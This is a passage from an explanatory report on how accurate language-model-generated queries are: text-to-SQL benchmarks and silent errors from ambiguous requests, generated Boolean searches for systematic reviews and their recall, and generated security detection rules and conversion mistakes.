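| GPT-4o without schema, queries that ran | 78.7% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
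| GPT-4o without schema, all questions | 50.5% | 43.9% | 40.1% |

On the largest databases, GPT-4o's score as a share of all questions is about ten points lower without the schema than with it. Counting only the queries that ran, its score is higher without the schema (77.8% versus 57.2%), but barely half of its queries ran without the schema, and Mishra and colleagues think that those were mostly the easy ones.

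A company choosing a system would want to know what share of all its questions the system will answer correctly. Someone who already has a result knows that the query ran, so the first figure is closer to what they need. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the largest databases, that figure implies that nearly one result in three was wrong.

Most of the failures were also silent. With the schema, GPT-4o failed on 243 of the 550 questions, and in 170 of those cases the query ran normally and returned the wrong rows. (ESQ-Bench also has a measure called "silent divergence", which exceeds 90% among GPT-4o's matching queries. It mostly counts queries that returned the right rows but used different SQL from the reference, so it should not be read as an error rate.)

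The larger databases imitate several things that make real ones difficult. In the bank's database, account balances are in a column called `ACCT_BAL_AMT_USD`, and customer information is spread across tables called `CUSTOMER`, `PARTY`, `CLIENT` and `COUNTERPARTY`. A column called `STATUS` can mean different things in different tables. Only about 40% of the connections between tables are declared in the schema, so the model has to infer the rest. The number of tables a query had to join was the strongest predictor of failure. But the questions about larger databases were also designed to be harder, with more traps such as missing values, so size alone does not explain the fall in scores.

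A query that works in other versions of SQL can fail or give a different result in Oracle. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dial*, asked a leading system for the ten highest-paid employees, and it ended the query with `LIMIT 10`, which works in MySQL but not in Oracle. Oracle returns an error, so the user knows something went wrong, but other differences produce no error. For example, Oracle treats an empty piece of text as a missing value, so a query that gives the right count elsewhere may give a different one in Oracle.

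A third benchmark, DevRev, comes from a real company's system for tracking support tickets and other work. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main difficulty as *nested* data, where a single field holds a list of records. For instance, each record in a ticket's `links` field gives the type of link, such as "blocks" or "resolves", and the ID of the linked item. To find the issues that a ticket blocks, a query has to expand the list into separate rows, keep the rows of the right type, and work out which table each ID belongs to. Once expanded, a ticket with three links takes up three rows, so a query that counts rows instead of distinct tickets will count it three times.

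Varadharajan and colleagues ran three existing systems on 900 questions of this kind and compared the results with each system's best published score on Spider 2.0-Snow:

| System | Spider 2.0-Snow | DevRev |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SQL | 73.1% | 27.2% |
| FlexSQL | 65.5% | 37.1% |
| ReFoRCE | 62.9% | 29.1% |

Their own system scored 91.7% on DevRev. When they withheld the descriptions of nested fields, sample values and similar details, its score fell by 15 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing what the fields contain.

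However, the real gap is probably smaller than the two columns suggest. The published scores may come from different models or settings, and APEX-SQL generated only one candidate per question on DevRev to keep costs comparable. The two benchmarks also define success differently. On DevRev, a query has to pass a series of fixed checks, run successfully, and then be accepted by a language model that sees the question, the query and a preview of the result. One of the checks rejects any query that uses `LIKE`, SQL's usual operator for matching part of a text. Varadharajan and colleagues built their system to pass these checks, but the other three were not. DevRev also doesn't compare the result with a reference, so a plausible wrong answer could pass.

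Another of their experiments suggests that the low scores are partly due to a lack of guidance. They gave ReFoRCE a second attempt at the questions it had failed, with a short hint about each, such as advice to plan a query in stages. Its overall score rose from 29.1% to 63.2%. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt itself, but a system that can improve this much with hints can handle at least some nested data.

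### From an average score to a single query

An average score is useful for decisions about many queries. If a department asks 1,000 questions similar to BIRD's and the system scores 82%, about 180 results will differ from the reference. That is enough to decide whether the system needs review or to estimate how many corrections to expect.

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to a single query because accuracy varies so much with the kind of question. On ESQ-Bench's smallest databases, GPT-4o with the schema correctly answered all the simple selection questions but only 44.4% of those that involved conditional logic. On the largest, it averaged 57.2%, but scored 86.7% on questions about hierarchies, for which its prompt contained specific instructions, and 23.5% on questions that joined several tables.

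A company can get a more relevant figure by testing the system on its own database, with typical questions and reference queries that an analyst has checked. If the system answers n randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that no more than 1% of answers are wrong therefore takes about 300 questions without a failure. The result applies only to similar questions on similar data, and the true error rate could be higher than 3/n if the scoring is lenient.

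Even a good test of this kind measures only the share of similar queries that are right. GPT-4o got 80% of the ten time-related questions right on ESQ-Bench's smallest databases. That figure is a reason to check the time condition in the query for failed logins in the last 24 hours, but someone has to read the `WHERE` clause to find out whether this particular query starts at midnight instead of 24 hours earlier.

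## Why can a query run without error and still answer a different question?

A query can run without error and still answer a different question because many requests have more than one reading, as "failed logins" did with locked accounts. If the model picks one reading without telling the user, and the user meant another, the result is a silent error.

The table shows five common sources of such errors. The missing-value example comes from *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026), and the others are BIRD questions analysed in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026).

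| Source of the error | Request | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| A term fits several columns | Schools in Riverside | 60 rows if Riverside is the county, seven if it is the city, six if it is the school district |
| A join repeats rows | How many accounts in North Bohemia dealt with a certain bank | 2,260 if the query counts joined rows, 55 if it counts each account once |
| A value is missing | Total revenue, when three orders add up to $100 and a fourth has no recorded amount | $100, because SQL's `SUM` skips the gap, or $150 if the fourth order was for $50 |
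| Rows tie | The tallest superhero | One hero, or the two who are equally tall |
| An average has several levels | The district with the highest average reading score | The district of the best single school, or the one with the best average across its schools |

Some of these answers are wrong. Someone who asks how many accounts there are wants 55, but BIRD's reference query returns 2,260. The superhero question, however, has two defensible answers, and only the user knows which one they want.

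One word can have many meanings inside a company. The database consultant Pinal Dave (2026) points out in *Text to SQL* that "revenue" may be gross or net, before or after refunds, and counted when the customer orders, when the goods ship or when the money arrives. Finance and sales may use different definitions every day without knowing that they differ.

### Two averages from the same two films

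Xu and colleagues' main example is a request for "the average rental price per day". Suppose a shop rents out two films at $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. There are two ways to compute the average:

```
SELECT AVG(price / days) FROM films;         -- 2.00
SELECT AVG(price) / AVG(days) FROM films;    -- 1.50
```

The first query calculates a daily price for each film, $3 and $1, and averages them to get $2.00. The second divides the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, to get $1.50. The results differ because the first query weights the films equally, while the second gives more weight to the longer rental. The second result is also what the shop earns per rental day if each film goes out once ($12 over eight days).

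The same choice affected an influential study, cited by Xu and colleagues, which found that countries with high public debt had average growth of -0.1% a year. The study first worked out each country's average growth and then took the average of those figures, which gave every country the same weight whether it had spent one year or twenty in heavy debt. When critics corrected the data and counted every high-debt year equally, the average was 2.2%.

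For the film request, all four models in Xu and colleagues' tests returned the average of the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one also gave the other result.

### How often models report a choice

A model might omit the second reading because it can't compute it, or because it stops after computing one. To tell these apart, Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge, which generates sets of three requests about the same database. For the film example, one request asks for "the average of each film's daily price", another for the average price divided by the average duration, and the open request just for the "average rental price per day". All other requirements are the same. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one reading of the open request, it could have computed the other.

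Xu and colleagues found these choices by looking for BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong as worded but right when given an exact description of the reference query. Some of these questions had left a choice open. SpecBridge then generated new queries on 12 existing databases, and a model edited each query to change one such choice. A set advanced only if the original and edited queries returned different results.

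Code and two reviewer models checked the wording, and 307 sets passed. Two of the researchers kept the 232 sets in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then dropped the kinds of choice on which benchmark reference queries almost always agree, leaving 204 sets.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Each answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly. But in the sets where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both for only 58% of the open requests, GPT-6 Sol for 48%, Haiku for 31% and GPT-6 Luna for 15%. The prompt asked the models to state any important assumption and to write SQL for other readings, so a system without those instructions would probably return both readings even less often.

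Ties were the hardest to notice. Sonnet returned both readings in only one of the 22 sets that involved a tie. For example, a request for the ten films with the most copies in stock can return 10 rows or 72, depending on whether the query includes every film tied at the cut-off. The query's `LIMIT` determines which, and no word in the request points to that choice.

Asking about other readings worked better than generating more candidates. On 55 of the sets, five queries from the same model included both readings at most 14 times, while a single response from Sonnet with an explanation included both 34 times. If a system votes among its candidates, they will therefore often agree even when the request is ambiguous.

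A benchmark with one reference query per question can't measure this problem, and it can penalise a valid answer. Xu and colleagues tested the four models on 79 BIRD questions that they judged to have a second valid reading. The models scored 25% against the reference queries and 57% when either reading counted as correct. Part of that increase probably comes from faulty reference queries rather than real ambiguity. For example, the reference query for a question about how many patients in a certain group are male counts 1,924 laboratory records instead of 45 patients.

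### Asking the user

A clarifying question can settle the choice before the system answers, but only if the system notices there is a choice. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 tasks that a system can't solve reliably without asking. Experts started with clear requests and made them ambiguous, for instance by using a vague phrase such as "elderly people" or by removing a definition from the documentation. A language model played the user. In the conversational version, the system could ask one question for each ambiguity plus three more, a limit representing the user's patience. If it completed the first request, it received a follow-up.

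GPT-5 completed both parts of 8.67% of the tasks in this version, and 17% if it could also decide when to explore the database. It failed some tasks because it asked weak clarifying questions. When Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two other models had obtained, it solved significantly more tasks.

Newer models do better but still stop asking too early. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from a simpler version of BIRD-INTERACT. They used only tasks that the model could solve when given all the clarifications in advance, so its scores are not comparable with GPT-5's. The model solved 22.8% without asking anything and 74.3% when it could ask. On average, a task had 3.6 ambiguities, but the model asked only 2.3 questions. In more than half of the tasks it solved, it made an assumption about at least one ambiguity instead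 of asking, and the assumption happened to match what the user meant.

Instructing the model to ask ten questions raised its accuracy to 88.9%, but on average, 2.9 of the questions were about points that didn't matter, and the simulated user had no answer to another 1.8. Asking the model to plan its questions helped, though it planned an average of 4.1 and asked only 3.3. Li and colleagues therefore made it keep a list of questions and blocked the final query until it had asked or deliberately removed each one. Accuracy rose to 81.3%, with an average of 4.2 questions per task. On a second set of 225 tasks, the model asked about more of the ambiguities with the list, but its accuracy was the same as when it asked freely (67.1%).

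In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, nine of them open-source, treated about half of ambiguous questions as if they were clear. But models seem to use clarification well once they have it. After a relevant reply from a simulated user, the models' accuracy was on average within three points of their accuracy when given the intended meaning in advance.

The system can still introduce errors if it rewrites the whole request to include the user's reply. Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of rewriting with simply adding the user's choice to the original request as an extra clause. Adding the clause led to a correct query 80.7% of the time, while the rewrites did 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points worse. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

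Users may also find it easier to recognise the right interpretation than to explain it. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, propose a panel that lists the possible interpretations of each ambiguous phrase and offers a slider for vague amounts such as "high". However, the panel can only offer interpretations that the system has found. On their benchmark, GPT-6 Sol returned the intended result only 51% of the time, even though it could question a simulated user.

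### Stating an assumption or answering every reading

A system can also answer at once and state the assumption it made. In Xu and colleagues' tests, when models stated how they had interpreted the request, the statement matched their SQL at least 99% of the time. But if the assumption is wrong, the user has to read the statement, notice that it differs from what they meant, and ask again. A vague statement doesn't help the user notice the difference. For example, "average rental price per day for each film rating" fits both the $2.00 answer and the $1.50 answer.

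Xu and colleagues suggest answering several readings of the request instead. In their method, Decide-Then-Answer, the model first lists the possible readings, each written out as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it. Otherwise, it writes queries for up to four readings in separate calls, and the system runs them and shows identical results only once. The user sees one main answer, with the others as alternatives.

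They tested the method on SpecBridge and on AMBROSIA, a benchmark that Saparina and Lapata published in 2024. AMBROSIA's ambiguities lie in the wording of the question rather than in the calculation. In "professors and students in engineering", to take an example from Sullutrone and colleagues, "in engineering" may describe only the students or both groups. The table shows how often each method returned every reading of an ambiguous request, averaged over Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol:

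| Method | SpecBridge | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 0% | 9% |
| One call that can return several queries | 50% | 24% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 63% | 38% |

The 63-point gain over a single answer on SpecBridge is less impressive than it looks, because one query can't cover two readings. The gain is about 13 points on each benchmark over a single call that can return several queries, which is a fairer comparison. Decide-Then-Answer was no less accurate than a single answer on clear requests. However, it missed at least one reading of most ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, so a user can't assume that the alternatives shown are complete.

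In a simulated conversation, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests on AMBROSIA, and 41 fewer on SpecBridge, than a system that asked a clarifying question whenever it found more than one possible reading. Compared with a system that gave a single answer, it needed 15 fewer turns on AMBROSIA and 22 fewer on SpecBridge, because the user asked again less often. However, it made 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request. The simulated user always recognised the right reading, but a real user might not when looking at three similar columns of numbers.

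Answering every interpretation of a request only makes sense when the queries just read data. If a user asks to delete "old" records, the system can't delete two different sets and let the user pick afterwards. It has to ask first, which also gives a person the chance to stop the query. A script that acts on results without a person present has a similar problem, since it needs one answer and can't determine which interpretation its owner meant.

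### What commercial assistants do

Xu and colleagues describe three commercial products from their documentation. If Snowflake's Cortex Analyst classifies a question as ambiguous, it returns no SQL and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question in situations specified by the people who set it up. Whether Microsoft's Fabric data agent asks one also depends on instructions from the people who configure it. When these products do answer, they use one reading of the question and state it, with wording such as "We interpreted your question as..." in Cortex Analyst.

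None of these products returns every interpretation of an ambiguous question by default. Xu and colleagues imitated this behaviour in their experiments but didn't run the products themselves, so their results don't show how often Cortex Analyst's classifier misses an ambiguity or how well a carefully configured Genie performs.

A company can remove some of the ambiguity before anyone asks a question. Pinal Dave recalls three companies that gave text-to-SQL to their business users and quietly stopped using it within a few months. The companies that benefited had agreed on one definition of revenue with their finance departments and allowed the system to use only that one. This is one consultant's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but the remedy addresses a real cause of silent choices. It covers only the choices someone foresaw, so a shared definition of revenue doesn't determine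 what to do when two regions tie for first place.

### Do extra readings wear users out?

Almost every request leaves some detail unspecified, and a system that pointed out every one would be tiresome. Users might also learn to ignore the alternatives it offered, including the ones that matter. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting a company set general conventions once for ties and rounding, which would otherwise come up in almost every question.

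False alarms are rare when a model answers in one call. In Xu and colleagues' tests, each model called the choice under test open in at most one of 204 specific requests that had already settled it. The models also offered alternatives on other points in 4 to 20 of the 204 responses. Decide-Then-Answer finds more choices, but its first step also found an open choice in 10% to 14% of the specific requests.

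Users only have to glance at an unnecessary alternative, but they have to spend a whole turn answering an unnecessary question. In the simulated conversations, only 20 of every 100 AMBROSIA requests were ambiguous, and a question could add at most one turn to each, so at least 15 of the 35 turns that Decide-Then-Answer saved must have come from avoiding unnecessary questions about clear requests. The objection is therefore stronger against asking than against showing alternatives, although none of these experiments measured how real users react to either.

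A system can reduce the burden further by checking whether a choice changes the result and showing the user both answers only when they differ. Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD questions that left a common choice open, and the other reading changed the answer to only 156 of them. As a compromise on ties, the system can follow a fixed convention and note when other rows tie at the cut-off.

Liang and colleagues apply this idea to clarifying questions. Their system, AskWise, runs the possible queries and asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the result. In simulated sales tasks, asking about every choice took four questions per task, 79% of them irrelevant. AskWise averaged fewer than one question and still reached the right answer every time, but the researchers had given it the complete list of possible interpretations and data corrections.

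Two readings of a request can give the same result now and different results later. In the revenue example, if the order with no recorded amount is still pending, adding up all orders gives $100, and so does adding up only completed orders. The system seems to have no reason to ask which the user meant. But if someone then fills in the missing $50, the first total becomes $150 and the second stays at $100. To see how common this is, Liang and colleagues swapped two values in one column of each test database. Of 1,206 pairs of queries, 424 gave matching results before the swap and different results after it. For a one-time question, the system can reasonably hide a choice that makes no difference. If the user saves the query and runs it every week, the system should mention the choice even when both readings return the same number today.

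## What do generated literature searches miss?

Generated literature searches tend to miss relevant studies that describe their subject in different words from the query. In most tests up to August 2025, searches written by general-purpose models missed more than half of the relevant studies. The best recent searches miss about a sixth to a third on average, and much more on some topics.

Missed studies matter most in a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a narrow question and weighs them together. Doctors rely on these reviews to choose treatments, and leaving out the trials that found no benefit can lead them to choose a treatment that doesn't work. The review team reads everything the search returns, so it can discard an irrelevant record in little time, but it never sees a study that the search misses, like the yoga trial in the earlier example. Specialist librarians therefore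 write long Boolean queries with many alternative words for each idea, and they may spend weeks on one query.

### How one line can lose half the studies

Take the earlier search for studies of exercise as a treatment for depression in teenagers. PubMed, a free database of medical research, also allows searches by *subject heading*, a standard label attached to a record whatever words its authors used. Its headings come from a list called MeSH (Medical Subject Headings). A fuller version of the search combines both:

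```
(exercise[tiab] OR "physical activity"[tiab] OR "Exercise"[Mesh])
AND (depression[tiab] OR depressive[tiab] OR "Depression"[Mesh])
AND (adolescen*[tiab] OR teen*[tiab] OR youth[tiab] OR "Adolescent"[Mesh])
```

The tag `[tiab]` matches a word in the title or abstract, and `[Mesh]` matches a heading. Suppose the database holds 20 relevant studies and this search returns 600 records, 18 of them relevant. Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and precision is 18/600, or 3%.

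Now suppose a model adds a fourth line, because the researcher wants to know whether exercise helps:

```
AND (remission[tiab] OR "symptom reduction"[tiab])
```

A trial whose abstract reports "lower scores on a depression scale" no longer matches. Or suppose the model leaves the fourth line out but writes `"Teenage Patients"[Mesh]` instead of `"Adolescent"[Mesh]`. MeSH has no such heading, so the term matches nothing. The other words in the group still work, but the search loses trials of "pupils aged 14 to 17", which only the real heading had caught. With imaginary but plausible numbers, the results might be:

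| Search | Records | Relevant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 18 | 90% | 3.0% |
| With the extra AND | 120 | 9 | 45% | 7.5% |
| With the invented heading | 420 | 13 | 65% | 3.1% |

Both mistakes raise precision, so the team would see slightly fewer irrelevant results and might think the search had improved. If the invented heading had been the only term in its group, the search would have returned nothing, and someone would have noticed.

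A model can miss every relevant study by wrongly turning part of a request into a search condition. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for a search on the immune response to rabies vaccines. The review title they supplied ended with the words "A systematic review and dose-response meta-analysis". GPT-4 and two smaller models restricted their searches to systematic reviews and meta-analyses. The review needed the original vaccine studies, and all three searches found none of them. The librarian's query found 95%, and OpenAI's o1 found 82%.

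### Three studies of the same prompts

*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023) tested ChatGPT by giving it the titles of published reviews, running its queries on PubMed, and counting how many of the relevant studies the queries found. ChatGPT's queries had higher precision than the experts' queries but much lower recall.

Two later studies reused the prompts. The table compares them on CLEF, a collection of about 70 reviews of diagnostic tests, with a prompt that includes one good example query:

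| Search | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own queries | 84% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT, 2023 study | 50.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 study | 13.9% | 28.4% |
| GPT-3.5, 2025 study | 51.1% | 10.6% |

The 2024 figures come from Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*. They tested seven models and ran most prompts five or ten times with different random settings. The 13.9% recall has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, which combines variation between reviews and between runs. They concluded that the results varied too much to rely on for systematic reviews.

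In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote two queries for studies of thyroid cancer found at autopsy, using the same prompt and random settings. The query written as plain text returned 78 records and found 35% of the relevant studies. The query written in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, returned three records, none of them relevant.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the gap between the first two studies to whether malformed queries were replaced. In 2023 they discarded these queries and asked ChatGPT again, but the 2024 study ran whatever the models produced. For the 2025 study they used software to check for unclosed brackets and misplaced operators, then to confirm that the query returned between one and a million records. If a query failed either check, the model tried again, up to 20 times. Recall in that study returned to about 50%.

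Misplaced brackets can't fully explain the drop in recall from 50% to 14%, because Staudinger and colleagues found them in only 1,771 of 11,200 queries (16%). The 2025 check also rejected correctly bracketed queries that returned nothing, but it would have accepted the thyroid query that returned three irrelevant records.

The output format made little difference on average. Switching from plain text to JSON raised GPT-3.5's recall from 51% to 56% and lowered a small Mistral model's recall from 48% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. The choice of model mattered more. With its best prompt, o1 reached 65% on CLEF. But the reviews and their search results are public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

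A fourth method gives the model a study already known to be relevant and asks it to build a query from that study's terms. On a second collection, Seed, which has 40 search topics, GPT-3.5's recall with this method was 3.5% in the 2024 paper and 64% in the 2025 one. The 2024 paper used a randomly chosen known study, while the 2025 paper used whichever one turned out to give the best query, which a real team couldn't know in advance. Wang and colleagues also joined the queries from all the known studies with OR. This raised recall to 74%, slightly above the experts' 72%, but only about one in 5,000 retrieved records was relevant.

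### Training a model on search results

All these models wrote queries without learning how well their earlier ones had worked. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, gave a small model that feedback. They collected 65,588 published systematic reviews and treated the studies cited in each review's results as the relevant ones. They trained on the older half. For each topic, the model wrote four queries, software ran them on PubMed, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of query more likely. In the main version, the score for a search with recall *r* and precision *p* was:

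```
score = 10r + 10r × log₁₀₁(1 + 100p)
```

The first term rewards recall alone, and the second rewards precision multiplied by recall, so precision adds little to the score if the search misses most of the studies. A search with 80% recall and 3% precision scores about 10.4, while one with 40% recall and 10% precision scores about 6.1. Correct formatting and syntax earned extra points, and a query that returned nothing lost 30 points.

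Switching the score to F3, a standard measure that already favours recall over precision, lowered the trained model's recall from 70% to 37%.

The table shows recall, followed by precision in parentheses, on the two older collections and on 1,000 reviews published after October 2024:

| Search | CLEF | Seed | New reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own queries | 84.6% (2.1%) | 72.4% (3.4%) | not tested |
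| AutoBool | 83.9% (5.0%) | 68.3% (1.4%) | 70.4% (3.0%) |
| o3, without this training | 74.5% (8.8%) | 70.3% (1.7%) | 68.7% (6.1%) |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 52.8% (10.8%) | 39.4% (3.8%) | 43.9% (6.4%) |

On CLEF, AutoBool nearly matches the experts while retrieving an average of 818 records per search, compared with their 14,327. The real difference may be smaller, because the software may have fetched only part of each list of results. The method accepts queries with up to 200,000 results, yet no model's average reaches 1,000 in any of the three tests.

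Results also varied widely between topics. On the new reviews, AutoBool found more than 80% of the relevant studies for only 47% of topics, and more than 90% for 32%. It did well on subjects with an established name, such as the eye disease keratoconus, but badly on dental procedures, compound terms, and broad words such as "validation" and "algorithm". The team expects small differences between training runs and says individual queries may not be reproducible even if the overall results are.

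### Is recall still too low?

Klerings (2025), in *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, reviewed the evidence up to August 2025 and concluded that large language models should at most supplement established search methods. In eight earlier studies, models without special training had an average recall (the share of relevant studies found) of 4% to 32%, and in newer studies it was 15% to 44%. Human-written searches typically had a recall of 88% and a precision (the share of results that are relevant) of 2%. Two specially trained models exceeded 90% recall, but their precision was at most 0.15%, so a team would have to read hundreds of records to find one relevant study.

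AutoBool and o3 have exceeded those figures. AutoBool combines high recall on CLEF with a manageable number of records, and o3 reaches about 70% recall without training for the task. o3 is the newest general-purpose model in these recall tests but is well behind current ones, so better results than the table shows are probably possible now. Klerings's practical conclusion still holds for the systems in the table. Reviews typically need recall of 80% to 90%, and the best of these searches falls short of 80% on more than half of new topics.

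Success in medicine may not carry over to other fields. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, tested searches for 1,212 reviews. Queries from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, found 9.9% of the relevant papers. The experts' queries found only 34.2%, because the researchers had to simplify them to search titles and abstracts alone. A search that compared the meaning of texts instead of using a Boolean query found 70.2%, but only 5.7% of its results were relevant.

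AI tools that search and write a review on their own can have other gaps. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared such tools with a published review of 102 articles about a weather pattern. It advises researchers to check whether older articles or whole publishers are missing from the results, and to find out which pages the tool was blocked from reading.

Most of these tests are biased towards human searchers because they count a study as relevant only if the original review included it. A generated search gets no credit for finding a relevant study that the review team overlooked. Klerings describes two evaluations in which Elicit, an AI search platform, found a few relevant articles that the traditional searches had missed.

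### Errors in searches that people write

Experts' searches often contain errors. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined 137 PubMed searches from published reviews and found at least one error in 92.7% of them and an error that could reduce recall in 78.1%. More than half lacked synonyms, about half lacked other forms of a word, and 22% lacked a suitable MeSH heading. Only 1.5% misused AND or OR.

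Schoones (2020) objected in *Redundancy of terms is not an error but plays a positive role* that the study had counted repeated terms as errors. Librarians include them deliberately because they can't know which word will find a crucial article. The objection weakens the 92.7% figure but not the 78.1%, since repetition doesn't reduce recall.

Neither percentage shows how many studies the searches missed. *The comparative recall of Google Scholar versus PubMed in identical searches* gives some idea. Rewriting the PubMed searches of seven reviews raised the share of included studies the searches found from 61% to 85%. Those reviews were chosen because their original searches missed the most, so the typical gap is smaller.

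To catch such errors, librarians use PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), in which a second librarian works through a checklist before anyone runs the search. The checklist covers the operators, subject headings, free-text words, spelling, syntax, any limits such as language or date, and how well the search represents the question. In the exercise example, the second librarian would probably ask why a trial has to mention remission, and could look up "Teenage Patients" in MeSH and find that it doesn't exist.

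Models can help with this check but are less useful for fixing the errors. In a small experiment that Klerings describes, models found 75% to 93% of the errors planted in six searches, compared with 93% for people. However, none produced more than two corrected searches that ran.

A PRESS reviewer sees the query but not the studies it misses, so it helps to test the search as well. If the team knows of ten relevant studies and the search finds only six, the search needs more work. Finding all ten is weaker evidence that the search is good, because the studies a team knows about are often the easiest to find.

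### Who benefits from a generated Boolean query?

Many library databases now turn a plain-language question into a Boolean query. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* (2026), argues that this helps few of their users. It helps beginners who type a whole sentence into a strict Boolean search and get no results. Experts already write better queries than the model. The largest group of users types a few sensible keywords and usually gets the relevant papers somewhere in a list of thousands. They need the system to put those papers at the top. The synonyms added by a generated query make the list longer and can move weaker matches up.

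Tay cites a study of Primo Research Assistant, a library search tool that generates Boolean queries. About 46% of its results were relevant, the same share as in librarians' searches, although only 7% of its results also appeared in theirs. But the test used questions that had returned nothing in the ordinary search, which is where a generated query helps most. Primo also reorders its results by meaning, so their relevance may not be due to the query alone.

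The argument about ranking applies less to systematic reviewers, because they read the whole list. A query that changes between runs is a bigger problem for them. When Tay repeated searches, Primo and Web of Science Research Assistant generated a different query about one time in five, and Scopus AI did so almost half the time. A review team can avoid this by saving and publishing one query, so that the database applies the same conditions for anyone who repeats the search, but this doesn't improve recall.

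Tay does expect models to match expert searchers eventually, by working as agents that look up headings, run a query, test it against known studies and revise it. Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, built a simpler agent that used GPT-5.5 to write Boolean queries, read the results and try again, with up to 100 model calls per question. On 86 questions about general web pages, it ranked results better than many conventional search systems, but not as well as the best systems that use a language model to reorder their results. It also found 438 highly relevant passages that the test's official judgements had not covered. However, the score depends only on the top ten results for each question, so an agent could do well and still miss most of the relevant documents.

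## What changes when the query becomes a standing security rule?

When a query becomes a standing rule, any mistake in it repeats on every run. A rule that matches too much raises the same false alarms day after day. If the rule is too narrow, it can miss an attack without anyone noticing, because a correct rule also produces no alerts when there is no attack.

When an analyst runs a log search once, they read the result. If a search for failed logins returns nothing on a busy Monday, the analyst will probably wonder why and check the filter. If the same search becomes a rule that runs every hour, it produces 8,760 results a year, and nobody opens the empty ones. A rule that filtered for "failed" when the logs use "failure" would never raise an alert, and the company might not discover the mistake until after a break-in.

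False alarms are at least visible, but they take analysts' attention away from real ones. Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's logs, receive an average of 5,000 alerts a day, according to a figure cited in *Towards Small Language Models for Security Query Generation in SOC Workflows* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025).

### One rule in several languages

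Security teams collect logs in different products, each with its own query language, such as KQL in Microsoft Sentinel and Search Processing Language (SPL) in Splunk. *Sigma* is a vendor-neutral format for writing a rule once and converting it to any of these languages. Its main public collection contains more than 3,600 rules.

Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, give an example that involves `curl.exe`, a program that usually downloads files from the web. An address that starts with `file:///` makes it read a file on the same computer instead, which is unusual enough to be worth an alert. In simplified form, the Sigma rule is:

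```
title: Local file read with curl
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  program:
    Image|endswith: '\curl.exe'
  command:
    CommandLine|contains: 'file:///'
  condition: program and command
```

The `logsource` part specifies which logs to search, here the records of programs starting on Windows. The `detection` part defines two conditions, one on the program's file path and one on the command that started it, and the last line requires both. (The full rule also checks the program's original file name, which stays the same if someone renames the file.) Converted to KQL for Microsoft Defender, the rule becomes:

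```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FolderPath endswith @"\curl.exe"
| where ProcessCommandLine contains "file:///"
```

In Splunk it might be:

```
index=windows Image="*\\curl.exe" CommandLine="*file:///*"
```

Davaslioglu and Kompella asked several models to write this rule from a description and some hints about the fields and conditions. Their own small model, Sigma-Hunter-Mistral, kept both conditions. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b kept only the one about `file:///`. Both rules got full marks for syntax and for using suitable fields, but they match different events:

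| Event (invented) | Both conditions | Only `file:///` |
|---|---|---|
| `curl.exe` reads a password file through a `file:///` address | alert | alert |
| A browser opens a saved report through a `file:///` address | no alert | alert |
| `curl.exe` downloads an update from the web | no alert | no alert |

The rule with the missing condition still catches everything the correct rule catches, but it also raises false alarms. If employees open saved pages this way 30 times each working day, it will raise about 7,500 a year. If the model instead adds an unnecessary condition, the rule misses attacks without any sign of trouble, like the literature search that required the word "remission".

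### Errors introduced by conversion

A correct rule can become wrong when a company moves it to another product. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ARULECON*, describe a Splunk rule that raises an alert when any one internet address has more than five failed logins. A language model converted it to YARA-L, Google's rule language, and left out the grouping by address:

```
aggregate: count() > 5             (wrong)
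aggregate: count() > 5 by src_ip   (right)
```

The wrong version is a valid query, but it adds up the failures from all addresses. In a large company that total is nearly always above five, so the alert would fire almost constantly without identifying the address responsible.

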